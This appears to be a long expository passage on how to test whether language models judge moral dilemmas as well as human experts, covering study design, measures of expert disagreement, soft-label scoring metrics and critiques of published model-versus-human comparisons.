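Language models add few independent votes to a grading panel. Kohli found that nine of them were worth about two, and adding more hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge how pairs of sentences relate. By a similar calculation, they were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. Their combined answers matched the distribution of human answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised that figure only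 slightly, to between 2.4 and 4.0.

### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to test the claim that a model agrees with American bioethicists about clinical dilemmas more closely than the average bioethicist does. This claim is about expert opinion, not whether the model's judgments are correct.

In a pilot, six bioethicists and the model judge 40 dilemmas. A leave-one-out comparison sets aside each bioethicist in turn. Instead of counting wins, it measures the model's advantage on each dilemma as the share of the other five who agree with the model minus the share who agree with the bioethicist set aside. Suppose this advantage has a standard deviation of 4 points between bioethicists, 14 points between dilemmas and 20 points from everything else. Changing the wording of the prompt shifts the model's average advantage by about 1 point.

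For the main study, the researchers draw names at random from a professional society's membership list until 30 bioethicists have agreed to take part. Each judges the same 200 new dilemmas, giving 6,000 judgments. At two minutes per dilemma, each person needs nearly seven hours, so the researchers have to spread the work over several paid sessions. The order of the dilemmas and of the two options is random for each person, and half of the panel sees a second wording of each dilemma. A few weeks later, everyone judges 20 of the dilemmas again, which shows how much of the disagreement comes from experts being inconsistent in their own judgments.

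The model answers every dilemma twice under each of five prompts, giving 2,000 answers. The prompts differ in wording but ask for the same judgment in the same format. Different prompts are more useful than extra runs of one prompt, because repeating a prompt cannot show how its wording affects the answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar pattern when language models judged the safety of 141 chatbot responses. Moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight runs of each cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

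The researchers score each of the model's answers separately and average the scores. If they took the majority of the ten answers instead, they would be comparing a small panel with individual people.

With these numbers, the variance of the model's average advantage is

$$\frac{0.04^2}{30} + \frac{0.14^2}{200} + \frac{0.20^2}{6000} + \frac{0.01^2}{5} \approx 0.00018$$

The standard error is therefore about 1.3 points, and the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 3.7 points. With a single prompt, the advantage would have to be about 4.5 points for the same chance of detection. The dilemmas contribute more than half of the variance, so any money for more judgments would be better spent on adding dilemmas than on adding people.

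The formula slightly overstates the study's precision, because the same 30 people are both compared with the model and used to set the standard for judging it. The pilot is a bigger concern because it included only six bioethicists, so its estimated standard deviation of 4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 2.5 to 10. If the true value were 8, the study could reliably detect only an advantage of about 5 points or more. The researchers should decide beforehand whether a study with that limit would still be useful, and recruit more people if not.

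Before collecting the main data, they publish a plan that fixes every choice that could affect the result:

1. **The participants and dilemmas.** The plan names the membership list, the rules for excluding careless participants, and the final numbers of people and dilemmas. Nobody looks at the comparison before data collection ends, since stopping as soon as the model is ahead would favor the model.
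2. **The model.** The plan specifies the exact version, the settings, the five prompts and the number of runs. A refusal to answer counts as agreeing with nobody. The dilemmas stay unpublished until the model has answered them.
3. **The main result.** This is the average advantage, with a 95% confidence interval from resampling both the bioethicists and the dilemmas. The claim succeeds only if the whole interval is above zero.
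4. **The secondary result.** This is the number of bioethicists the model clearly beats, meaning that a one-sided 95% interval for its advantage over that person is above zero. If it beats 24 of the 30, it beats at least about 64% of bioethicists.
5. **Other models.** If the researchers test several models, they report all of them and correct for the number of tests.

Fixing the prompts in advance is particularly important because trying another prompt is easy. Messing cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of research that used language models to label data. Dishonest researchers could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing a model and prompt that gave the result they wanted.

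## What if the experts' disagreement is not error?

The accuracy tests described so far assume that each dilemma has one correct answer. If the widow's question has one, at least two of the five ethicists got it wrong. If both answers are defensible, perhaps none of them was wrong, and a model can't be more correct than they are by picking a side.

### The case that some of the experts are mistaken

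The simplest argument that disagreement involves error is that "he ought to tell her" and "he ought not to tell her" contradict each other, so they can't both be true. Ethicists who disagree usually behave as if they accept this. They give each other reasons and sometimes change their minds, which would be odd if they were only reporting tastes. Moral opinion has also been badly wrong before. Many educated people once defended slavery, and few philosophers today would call that view one defensible answer among several.

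Believing in several independent values doesn't undermine this argument. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that no formula ranks them. He still thought there was a fact about what someone ought to do in a particular case, although nobody could be certain of it.

There is also evidence that people's moral answers contain a lot of noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each participant completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs of patients twice. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when many considerations conflicted.

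If two people lean the same way but each departs from that leaning 20% of the time, they will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If each departs from it 6% of the time, the figure is 11%. Two ValuePrism physicians disagreed on about 38% of cases, so inconsistency of this size could account for much of a panel's disagreement, though physicians may be more consistent than the public. Some of the changes may also have been deliberate. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants moved toward simpler rules that used fewer facts about the patients.

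### The case that several answers are defensible

Suppose someone has thought hard about the widow's question and finds neither option better. If the two options were exactly equal, any small extra reason to tell the widow should settle the matter, such as saving her an afternoon of searching through old bank statements. But most people who were torn before would still be torn. Some philosophers conclude that the options are neither equal nor ranked, and Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par". If so, the brother could reasonably do either.

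Critics reply that being torn may only reflect ignorance. Someone who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier will still be unsure after adding a sock to one of them, even though one is heavier. The argument is therefore stronger for people who think they understand both options fully and still can't rank them.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labeling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. At the objective end are tasks such as counting the words in a document, where any disagreement is a mistake. Identifying sexist language is at the subjective end, where people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll argue that items of this second kind have no single correct label.

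They also warn against forcing agreement on such tasks. In one project, researchers wrote such strict rules for coding violence on television that their raters agreed well, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

This argument works well for a product that is supposed to match its users' views, which is the use Kraus and Kroll have in mind. It is weaker for moral questions, because the fact that people rely on their own beliefs doesn't show that all those beliefs are right.

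### Asking which answers are reasonable

A forced choice can make experts look more divided than they are. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish real differences of view from lapses of attention and from the effect of having to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. They write the shares of raters who choose each answer as

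$$o = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ lists the share of raters who hold each possible set of reasonable answers, such as "only tell her" or "both". The matrix $E$ contains the probabilities that a rater reports the wrong set by mistake, and $F$ contains the probabilities that a rater picks each answer from a given set.

Two different professions could produce the same vote on the widow's question, even with no lapses. In the first, 60% of ethicists accept only "tell her" and 40% accept only "keep the promise". In the second, 20% accept only the first answer, 20% accept only the second, and 60% accept both. If two thirds of those who accept both choose "tell her" when forced to pick one, that answer gets 0.20 + 0.60 × 2/3 = 60% of the vote, the same as in the first profession. But 40% of the first profession accept "keep the promise", compared with 80% of the second.

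Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a model that performed up to 34% worse than the one their method selected.

If most panelists mark both answers as reasonable, that supports treating the case as open. The result is harder to interpret if panelists still reject the other side's answer after reading its arguments. Either error or an open case could explain that, and further polling would not show which.

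### Scoring a predicted split

If experts disagree because some are mistaken, a better model is one that is right more often. If several answers are defensible, a model can still be better at predicting how experts' answers will split, or less likely to give an answer that hardly any expert accepts. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that taking this variation seriously requires evaluations that go beyond accuracy.

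To evaluate a predicted split, researchers compare it with the panel's soft label. Let $p_k$ be the share of the panel that gives answer $k$ and $q_k$ the share that the model predicts. Three common measures are

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 q_k, \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

$$\text{JS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}$$

*Cross-entropy* $H(p,q)$ is low when the model gave high probability to the answers raters chose. Its minimum is the panel's own entropy $H(p,p)$, so even a perfect prediction of a divided panel scores above zero. *Total variation distance* (TV) is the share of votes that would have to change to turn one split into the other.

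The *Jensen–Shannon distance*, JS, compares both splits with their midpoint, $m = (p+q)/2$. It is the square root of the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$ and $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$. The first, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = H(p,m) - H(p,p)$, is the extra cross-entropy from using $m$ in place of $p$, and the second is the same for $q$. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) prefers JS to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because JS is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1. Some papers report the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is JS squared.

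The table scores five predictions against the panel's 60–40 split on the widow's question.

| Predicted share for "tell her" | Cross-entropy | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 2.67 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The 40% prediction misidentifies the majority view, but it scores at least as well as the 80% prediction on every measure. A model can therefore predict the split fairly well and still get the panel's preferred answer wrong.

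Cross-entropy heavily penalizes misplaced certainty. A model that gives almost the same verdict every time it is asked about a case, as most did on ValuePrism, will score badly on contested cases if researchers treat its repeated verdicts as a prediction of how the experts split. Asking it directly for percentages would be a fairer test. Training may also help. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models became more willing to express indecision after training on a small number of human decisions, but they still did not match people on when indecision was appropriate.

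### A perfect prediction still misses a small panel

Suppose ethicists in general split 70–30 on a dilemma and a model predicts exactly that. A panel of five can't split 70–30, and chance may produce a 5–0 or a 2–3 vote. Averaged over all possible panels, the perfect prediction is off by 0.17 in total variation. The average error is 0.42 against a single rater, 0.07 against 25 raters and 0.04 against 100. For panels of more than a few people, it is roughly

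$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true share for one answer and $n$ is the number of raters.

This noise can also make a worse prediction look better. Suppose the true split is 70/30. Against one rater, predicting 100% for the more popular answer has an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for predicting the true 70%. Against five raters, predicting 80% is very slightly better than predicting 70% (0.167 compared with 0.173). Total variation thus gives better scores to somewhat overconfident predictions when panels are small. With cross-entropy, the true split has the best expected score for a panel of any size.

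Researchers can allow for the noise by calculating how far a perfect model's answers would differ from the human ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum, with an average of 32 human judgments each, and asked each model for as many judgments as people had given. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 0.34 on average. Because both shares come from only about 32 answers, even a perfect model would have differed by about 0.10. Most of the gap was therefore not noise, at least for these models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

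Agreement between two halves of the human panel is another reference point. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the average total variation distance was 0.49 between a group of models and the human raters, 0.45 between two halves of the human raters, and 0.75 for a randomized baseline. The models were almost as close to the human raters as the two halves were to each other. As with correlations, though, the agreement between two halves is not the best possible score.

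### Scruples and the best possible score

The largest data set that treats moral disagreement this way is *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), which contains 32,766 anecdotes from a forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members reply that the poster was wrong, the other person was, everybody was or nobody was, or that they need more information. The data set contains 626,714 such judgments. Some anecdotes drew thousands, but the median anecdote drew eight. If opinion on an anecdote truly splits 70–30, a perfect prediction would still differ from the split among eight respondents by 13 percentage points on average.

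Lourie and colleagues wanted to know the highest score that any model could get against such noisy labels. They imagined an *oracle* that knows how the whole community would divide on each anecdote but not which members happened to reply. Their estimate of its score, called BEST, assumes that the data arise in two steps:

$$p_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha), \qquad Y_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(p_i, N_i)$$

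Each anecdote $i$ has a true split $p_i$. The $N_i$ people who reply are a random sample, and their votes give the counts $Y_i$. The *Dirichlet distribution* describes how the true splits vary between anecdotes. For two answers, $\alpha = (1, 1)$ makes every split equally likely, and larger equal values make even splits more common.

BEST first fits $\alpha$ to all the votes. It then uses the votes on each anecdote to work out which true splits are plausible, and averages the oracle's score over them. If answer $k$ gets $Y_{ik}$ votes on anecdote $i$, the plausible splits follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_k + Y_{ik}$.

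To apply the method to the ethicists' ten dilemmas, suppose a larger set of similar dilemmas gave $\alpha = (2, 2)$. For a 3–2 vote, the parameters become 5 and 4, and there is a 64% chance that the panel's majority is also the majority among all ethicists. For a 4–1 vote, the chance is 86%. The panel had three 3–2 votes and seven 4–1 votes, so an oracle that always named the majority view among all ethicists would match the panel label on about 79% of the dilemmas on average.

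In simulations with known true splits, BEST's estimates of the oracle's accuracy were off by 0.1% when the data resembled Scruples and by 1.1% when each item had only three raters. Both drew their data from the model that BEST assumes. In a third simulation, the true splits followed a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, and the error was again 1.1%. None of the simulations included forum members influencing each other's verdicts, which would make the community look more united than it is.

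BEST gives another example of human performance falling well short of the ceiling. Lourie and colleagues used macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all five verdicts equally. On the anecdotes, the human score was 0.49 and the oracle's estimated score was 0.71. The language models of the time reached only about 0.31, but that figure is dated, since Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed individual respondents on Scruples in AltRA-Test.

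### Models that learn from disagreement

Training a model only on majority answers discards the difference between a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote, which soft labels preserve. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained small language models on logic items, each labeled by 100 people. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the people's disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, compared with 0.49 with majority labels. Accuracy barely changed (77.8% compared with 76.9%), so soft labels mainly helped the model learn which items divide people.

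Adding the same amount of uncertainty to every majority label did not produce this benefit. Kohli also found that about 10 raters per item gave most of the improvement in matching the distribution, but that learning which items are contested took about 20 to 50. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that training on one randomly drawn rater's answer at a time works about as well as training on the raters' averaged answers, though the results get worse if the same draw is reused for too long.

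Even a soft output can be ambiguous. A prediction of 50% could mean that raters are likely to split evenly, or that they are likely to be nearly unanimous but either side is equally probable. Lourie and colleagues distinguish these cases by having the model predict the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the raters' split. Parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average of 50%, but the first implies a 33% chance that five raters are unanimous and the second only a 7% chance.

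Other models predict each rater's judgment separately and then combine the predictions, which lets users choose whose opinions count. This method is called *jury learning*. A hospital could ask for the predicted verdict of a jury with equal numbers of physicians, nurses and patients' representatives. Choosing the jury is a value judgment, but the hospital would at least make it openly instead of inheriting it from whoever labeled the data.

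A large language model can predict a person's answers without further training if the prompt contains some of their past answers. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave models ten earlier answers from a rater and asked for that rater's answer to a new item. The models picked up personal habits, such as one rater's unusually frequent use of the middle of a scale. However, they often predicted unanimity on items that looked simple but divided people.

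### The 2025 shared task on disagreement

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested these methods on four data sets. Teams predicted the soft label for each item in the first task and each rater's own answer in the second.

For soft labels on unordered answers, the organizers used the *Manhattan distance*, which is twice the total variation distance for a single yes-or-no question. For ordered scales, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which also counts how far votes have to move. Moving every vote from 4 to 5 gives a distance of 1, and moving every vote from 1 to 5 gives a distance of 4. Total variation would treat these errors as equal. For individual answers, they used the error rate or the average distance from the true answer as a share of the scale.

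Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The table compares the best score on each data set with the score of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution. Lower scores are better, and scores on different data sets are not comparable.

| Data set | Raters in total | Soft labels: best (baseline) | Individual answers: best (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
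| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Similarity of questions, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| Logic (the data Chew and colleagues analyzed) | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

The three highest-ranked teams all predicted each rater's answers first and then combined the predictions into soft labels. The winning team found that examples of a rater's past answers helped a great deal, while age and gender hardly helped. The verdicts of ethicists on a panel might likewise be easier to predict from their earlier verdicts than from their backgrounds.

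Prediction improved most on the two data sets where the same four people rated every item and explained their answers. On irony, only the winning team predicted individuals' ratings significantly better than the baseline; its error rate was 28.9%, compared with the baseline's 31.6%.

The organizers dropped cross-entropy, their metric in earlier editions, because research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. But the replacement has the small-panel problem described above. The irony items had about five raters each, and if opinion on every item truly split 70–30, a perfect model would score about 0.35. The winning 0.422 may therefore be much closer to the best possible score than it appears.

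No data set in the competition involved moral judgment, and every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show whether a model could predict the moral judgments of an ethicist whose answers it had never seen.

### Two readings of the same exam rules

The Thai bar-exam marks in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* show how a panel can split between two coherent readings. Examiners mark both the correctness of the final answer and the quality of the reasoning, but the marking rules don't specify how to mark an essay that reaches the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law.

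Three of the 15 essays had this flaw, a missing citation. Examiner A considered their reasoning unusable and gave them 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10. Examiners B and C considered it good despite the omission and gave them between 6 and 8. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because all three examiners noticed the omission and A applied the strict reading to all three essays. Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners was 0.36 over all 15 essays but 0.75 on the ten that answered the other two exam questions.

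Of the 26 language models that marked the same essays, 22 gave the three disputed ones an average of 5 or more, in or near the range of B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.3, but it was inconsistent and gave one essay 5.5. Larger and more expensive models were no more likely to adopt the strict reading.

On one essay, the examiners' marks were 1, 7 and 8, which average 5.3. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave it 5.5. They would look almost perfect if scored against the average, even though their mark was far above one examiner's and below the other two. A soft label would record that one of the three examiners would have failed the essay.

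The usual ways of improving a panel's reliability would also have removed the minority view. The study calculated alpha for every group of three drawn from the examiners and three leading models. Alpha was at most 0.49 for groups that included examiner A and at least 0.63 for groups that didn't. Excluding the least typical rater would therefore raise alpha, but the panel would no longer represent the strict reading.

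The sample is tiny, however, and nobody asked A to reconsider after hearing the other examiners' reasons.

### What a model can claim on contested dilemmas

Researchers can claim that a model predicts expert opinion better than experts do, but only if the experts make predictions too. An ethicist who answers "tell her" is judging the case, not estimating that 100% of colleagues agree. Researchers should ask ethicists what share of the profession would choose each answer, then score their estimates and the model's by cross-entropy against a separate panel's answers. Lourie and colleagues warn that such predictions are hard to get from people, so the ethicists may need practice first.

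Evidence can also support the claim that a model's answers stay within the defensible range. Researchers could ask ethicists to mark every answer they find reasonable, and count an answer as defensible if, say, at least 20% of them accept it. They should fix that threshold in advance, because it determines how small a minority still counts. The panel must also be large enough to be likely to include the minority. If exactly 20% of ethicists accept an answer, there is a 33% chance that nobody on a random panel of five does. A panel of 14 brings that chance below 5%. If the model gives fewer answers outside the range than the average ethicist, it is better in that limited sense.

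The model's reasons need to be checked separately from its verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three leading models matched the human majority's verdict 88% to 89% of the time. But on cases about duties, the principles that people and models selected overlapped by only 0.235, where 1 would mean identical selections. A model can therefore reach a verdict within the defensible range for reasons that few of the experts share.

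Neither claim implies that the model is more often correct. Showing that would still require evidence other than the experts' votes, because a lone ethicist who is right, for example, would fall outside the defensible range.

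## Has any study shown a model beating experts at moral judgment?

Several studies report that models match or beat people at moral judgment. In most of them the people were not ethicists, and none of the best-known studies measured how often the models or the people were right.

### One columnist

The best-known claim comes from Dillion and colleagues, whose 900 raters, all from the United States, scored GPT-4o's advice above Kwame Anthony Appiah's. The study included only one ethicist, so it supports no conclusion about ethicists in general.

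Ratings of advice can depend on style as well as substance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which may explain part, but not all, of its lead. The raters could also often tell which advice came from a model.

The same problem affected an earlier experiment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate answers to moral questions without knowing who had written them. The raters judged GPT-4's answers more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than those of university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style. Outscoring undergraduates is also weak evidence that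 a model can beat experts.

GPT-4o may also have been trained on some of Appiah's columns. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* notes that the period covered by the model's training data overlaps at least partly with the columns that Dillion and colleagues used. A model trained on Appiah's reply to a dilemma could beat him by repeating his best points in smoother prose. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the study's design doesn't rule it out.

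The same paper reports a better-controlled comparison with Appiah. Its 20 dilemmas all appeared after GPT-4's release, and GPT-4 received one of his replies as an example of style. In the pilot, people recruited online preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time. In the main study, 212 people who didn't know the source of the advice preferred GPT-4's 53.7% of the time. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, they rated the two sources 0.11 points apart, not a significant difference.

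Even the small lead in preferences is uncertain, because the model's popularity varied a lot between dilemmas. The reported standard deviation between dilemmas is 0.62 in log-odds, so with 20 dilemmas the standard error is at least 0.62/√20, or 0.14. Adding the variation between people gives a 95% interval of very roughly 46% to 62% for the model's share of choices, so we can't tell from this study whose advice people would prefer on other dilemmas of this kind.

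When another group saw which advice came from ChatGPT, the model's share fell about 7 points, to 46.8%. That drop was larger than the model's advantage without labels, when its share was less than 4 points above an even split.

The pilot also included 17 academics and clergy with experience in ethical decision-making, which partly answers the objection to lay graders. Eleven of them chose between Appiah's answers and GPT-4's, and picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. The paper's confidence interval for the odds corresponds to a range of about 34% to 75%, so these experts might clearly prefer either Appiah or the model.

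The paper nevertheless describes the two sources as equally useful, based on the whole pilot sample, where the difference in ratings lay between 0.26 points in Appiah's favor and 0.48 points in GPT-4's. That range would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of half a point, but the paper mentions no margin fixed in advance, and most of these raters were laypeople or business students. Scientific American quotes one of the researchers, Christian Terwiesch, as saying that a persuasive writer can also persuade people that the advice is good.

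### Several philosophers

In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues compared six models with a broader group of people, made up of laypeople and 12 professional philosophers recruited through the researchers' own networks. All three groups answered the same 12 new cases, which mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Each philosopher answered three cases, and nine of the philosophers wrote at least one of the answers that the researchers selected for grading.

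None of the models was significantly better than the laypeople at identifying the morally relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, scoring 0.35 below the laypeople on the Bradley–Terry scale, which is equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were also significantly worse than the laypeople. The models' one advantage over the laypeople was that Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at noticing what further information would help.

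The graders' limited agreement may help explain why the philosophers did not score significantly better than the laypeople on any of the five questions. For each pair of answers to a case, about eight members of the public chose the better one, and on average 73% of them sided with the majority. Eight people tossing coins would average about 64%, because chance alone usually gives one answer more votes. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the graders agreed more than chance would predict, but only modestly. An advantage that only a trained reader would notice could easily have gone undetected with graders this inconsistent.

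Kilov and colleagues also treated the philosophers as a single source of answers and compared every source with laypeople, so their published results do not show how many of the nine philosophers any model beat.

Models had a much larger lead in a newer comparison on a different task. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared proposals for escaping a choice between two bad options, either by a compromise or by reframing the problem. The proposals came from three models and from people, and were compared in pairs on 100 dilemmas. If all four sources were equally good, each would win half of its comparisons. The human proposals won 29.3% overall for compromises and 23.7% for reframed alternatives. They did best on feasibility, where the reframed ones won 43%.

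That gap is far larger than any in the comparisons with Appiah, and inventing a third option is an important part of giving moral advice. But the results table labels these writers only as "Human", so the result doesn't support a claim about ethicists. The objections about style that apply to ratings of advice also apply to preferences between proposals.

### Closer to the average than 555 people

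*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4.5 could predict people's average ratings of 555 everyday situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. The scale ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). There were also 555 participants, and each rated 50 situations, which gave about 40 ratings per situation. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's were.

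A good predictor of the average rating should beat nearly everyone in this kind of contest. The typical standard error of an average rating was 0.32 points. With 40 ratings per average, that implies a standard deviation among individual ratings of about 0.32 × √40, or 2.0 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical participant would miss the average by about 0.8 times that, or 1.6 points, while GPT-4.5 missed it by 0.68.

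Most of a participant's 1.6 points of error may reflect a difference of opinion rather than a mistake. Someone who thinks kissing at the movies is perfectly fine is reporting an opinion, but the scoring method treats its distance from the average opinion as error. A model that only estimates the average avoids this penalty.

A fairer measure is the panel-equivalent number, which can also be calculated from average errors. If $\sigma$ is the spread of individual ratings, $s$ is the standard error of the reference average and $e$ is the model's average error, it is roughly

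$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{(e/0.8)^2 - s^2}$$

The subtraction allows for noise in the reference average, which would give even a perfect model an error of about 0.26 points. The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Panel-equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 6 or 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 4 |
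| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 4 |

These numbers are approximate because they rest on the assumption that the models' errors also follow a bell curve. They still show that a model that beats 98% of individuals can be about as accurate as the average of four individuals' judgments.

The researchers also asked participants for their own ratings, but asked the models to estimate the average rating a group of Americans would give. They let the models use decimals and averaged five answers from each. Decimals made little difference, since GPT-4.5 still beat 553 participants after rounding. The difference in instructions is more serious. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is partly an estimate of a shared norm. This is plausible for belching in an elevator, but less so for moral questions on which people knowingly hold minority views.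 The researchers suggest that future studies also ask people to predict the average.

The models often made their largest errors on the same situations. People rated reading in church at 6.4, presumably because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 rated it at 2.7. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Across all situations, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so the success of four models counts as fewer than four independent confirmations.

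Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about GPT-4o and an older model. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the models' predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models rated good actions as better than people did and bad ones as worse. The two results are compatible, because a model can differ from the average in most situations and still be closer to it than a typical person is. Neither study shows how models compare with experts, since the raters were members of the public and many of Strimling and colleagues' situations concern manners.

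### A kappa of 0.85 against one of 0.755

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* doesn't claim that models outperformed people, though two of its figures seem to show that they did. On 500 moral questions, the three leading models agreed with the annotators' majority at a kappa of about 0.85, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.755. Comparing these figures would be a mistake for two reasons.

The first concerns the correction for chance. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement implied by each figure: $A_e = (A_o - \kappa)/(1 - \kappa)$.

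| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with the annotators' majority | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.22 |
| One annotator with another | 0.881 | 0.755 | 0.51 |
| One leading model with another | 0.912 | 0.815 | 0.52 |

The first two rows have almost the same raw agreement, so nearly all of the difference in kappa comes from the chance term. The first calculation probably pooled the answer options from five kinds of question ("morally wrong", "reasonable excuse", "option A better" and so on), which makes a chance match look rarer than it was, since each question had only two options. With the annotators' chance term, the best model's kappa would be about 0.77.

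The other reason is that a majority is easier to match than an individual. Three annotators judged each question by choosing between two answers. Their pairwise agreement of 0.881 means that they were unanimous on about 82% of questions and split 2–1 on the rest. An annotator therefore matched the majority about 94% of the time, more often than any model did. But that majority included the annotator's own vote, so it is more useful to compare how often the model agrees with a single annotator. Based on the published totals, that rate could be anywhere from 83% to 90%, depending on whether the model's mismatches fell on the unanimous or the split questions. Two annotators agree 88% of the time, so the model could be more or less typical than an annotator.

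The paper is mainly about the reasons behind the verdicts. In one set of questions, someone gives an excuse for not doing a duty, such as a driver who says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, the annotators' most common choice was "irrelevant", at 38%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

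Some of the other differences are smaller than they look. Two annotators' selections of principles in these cases overlapped by only 0.265, barely more than the 0.235 between people and models. People often disagree about which principle explains a verdict they share. On questions of everyday morality, the figures were 0.420 and 0.350. The leading models' selections there overlapped with each other by 0.687, much more than with people's.

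The models' judgments of what people deserve were also stricter. All the annotators labeled it reasonable for someone who sold a customer a nice truck to expect good word of mouth in return, but the leading models did not. It isn't obvious which label is right. The annotators were five people of broadly Central European background, and the paper doesn't present them as a panel of ethicists.

### Grading against philosophers' rubrics

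*MoReBench* comes closer to testing expertise, because 53 experts with training in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had doctorates, wrote its scoring criteria. For each dilemma, one expert listed at least 20 criteria for good reasoning and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed the list. A language model, GPT-oss-120b, then decided which criteria a response satisfied. The tested models did well at avoiding harmful recommendations but often failed to explain how conflicting considerations fit together.

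The model rankings are a reason for caution. The largest model in a family often scored below a smaller one, and scores barely correlated with performance in mathematics, programming or general reasoning. *MoReBench* mainly graded the reasoning that models produce before they answer, and for most commercial models, only a generated summary of that reasoning was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27% of the criteria for logical reasoning, one of the lowest results. But when Zhu and Lazar scored 13 models' responses on the full rubrics, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

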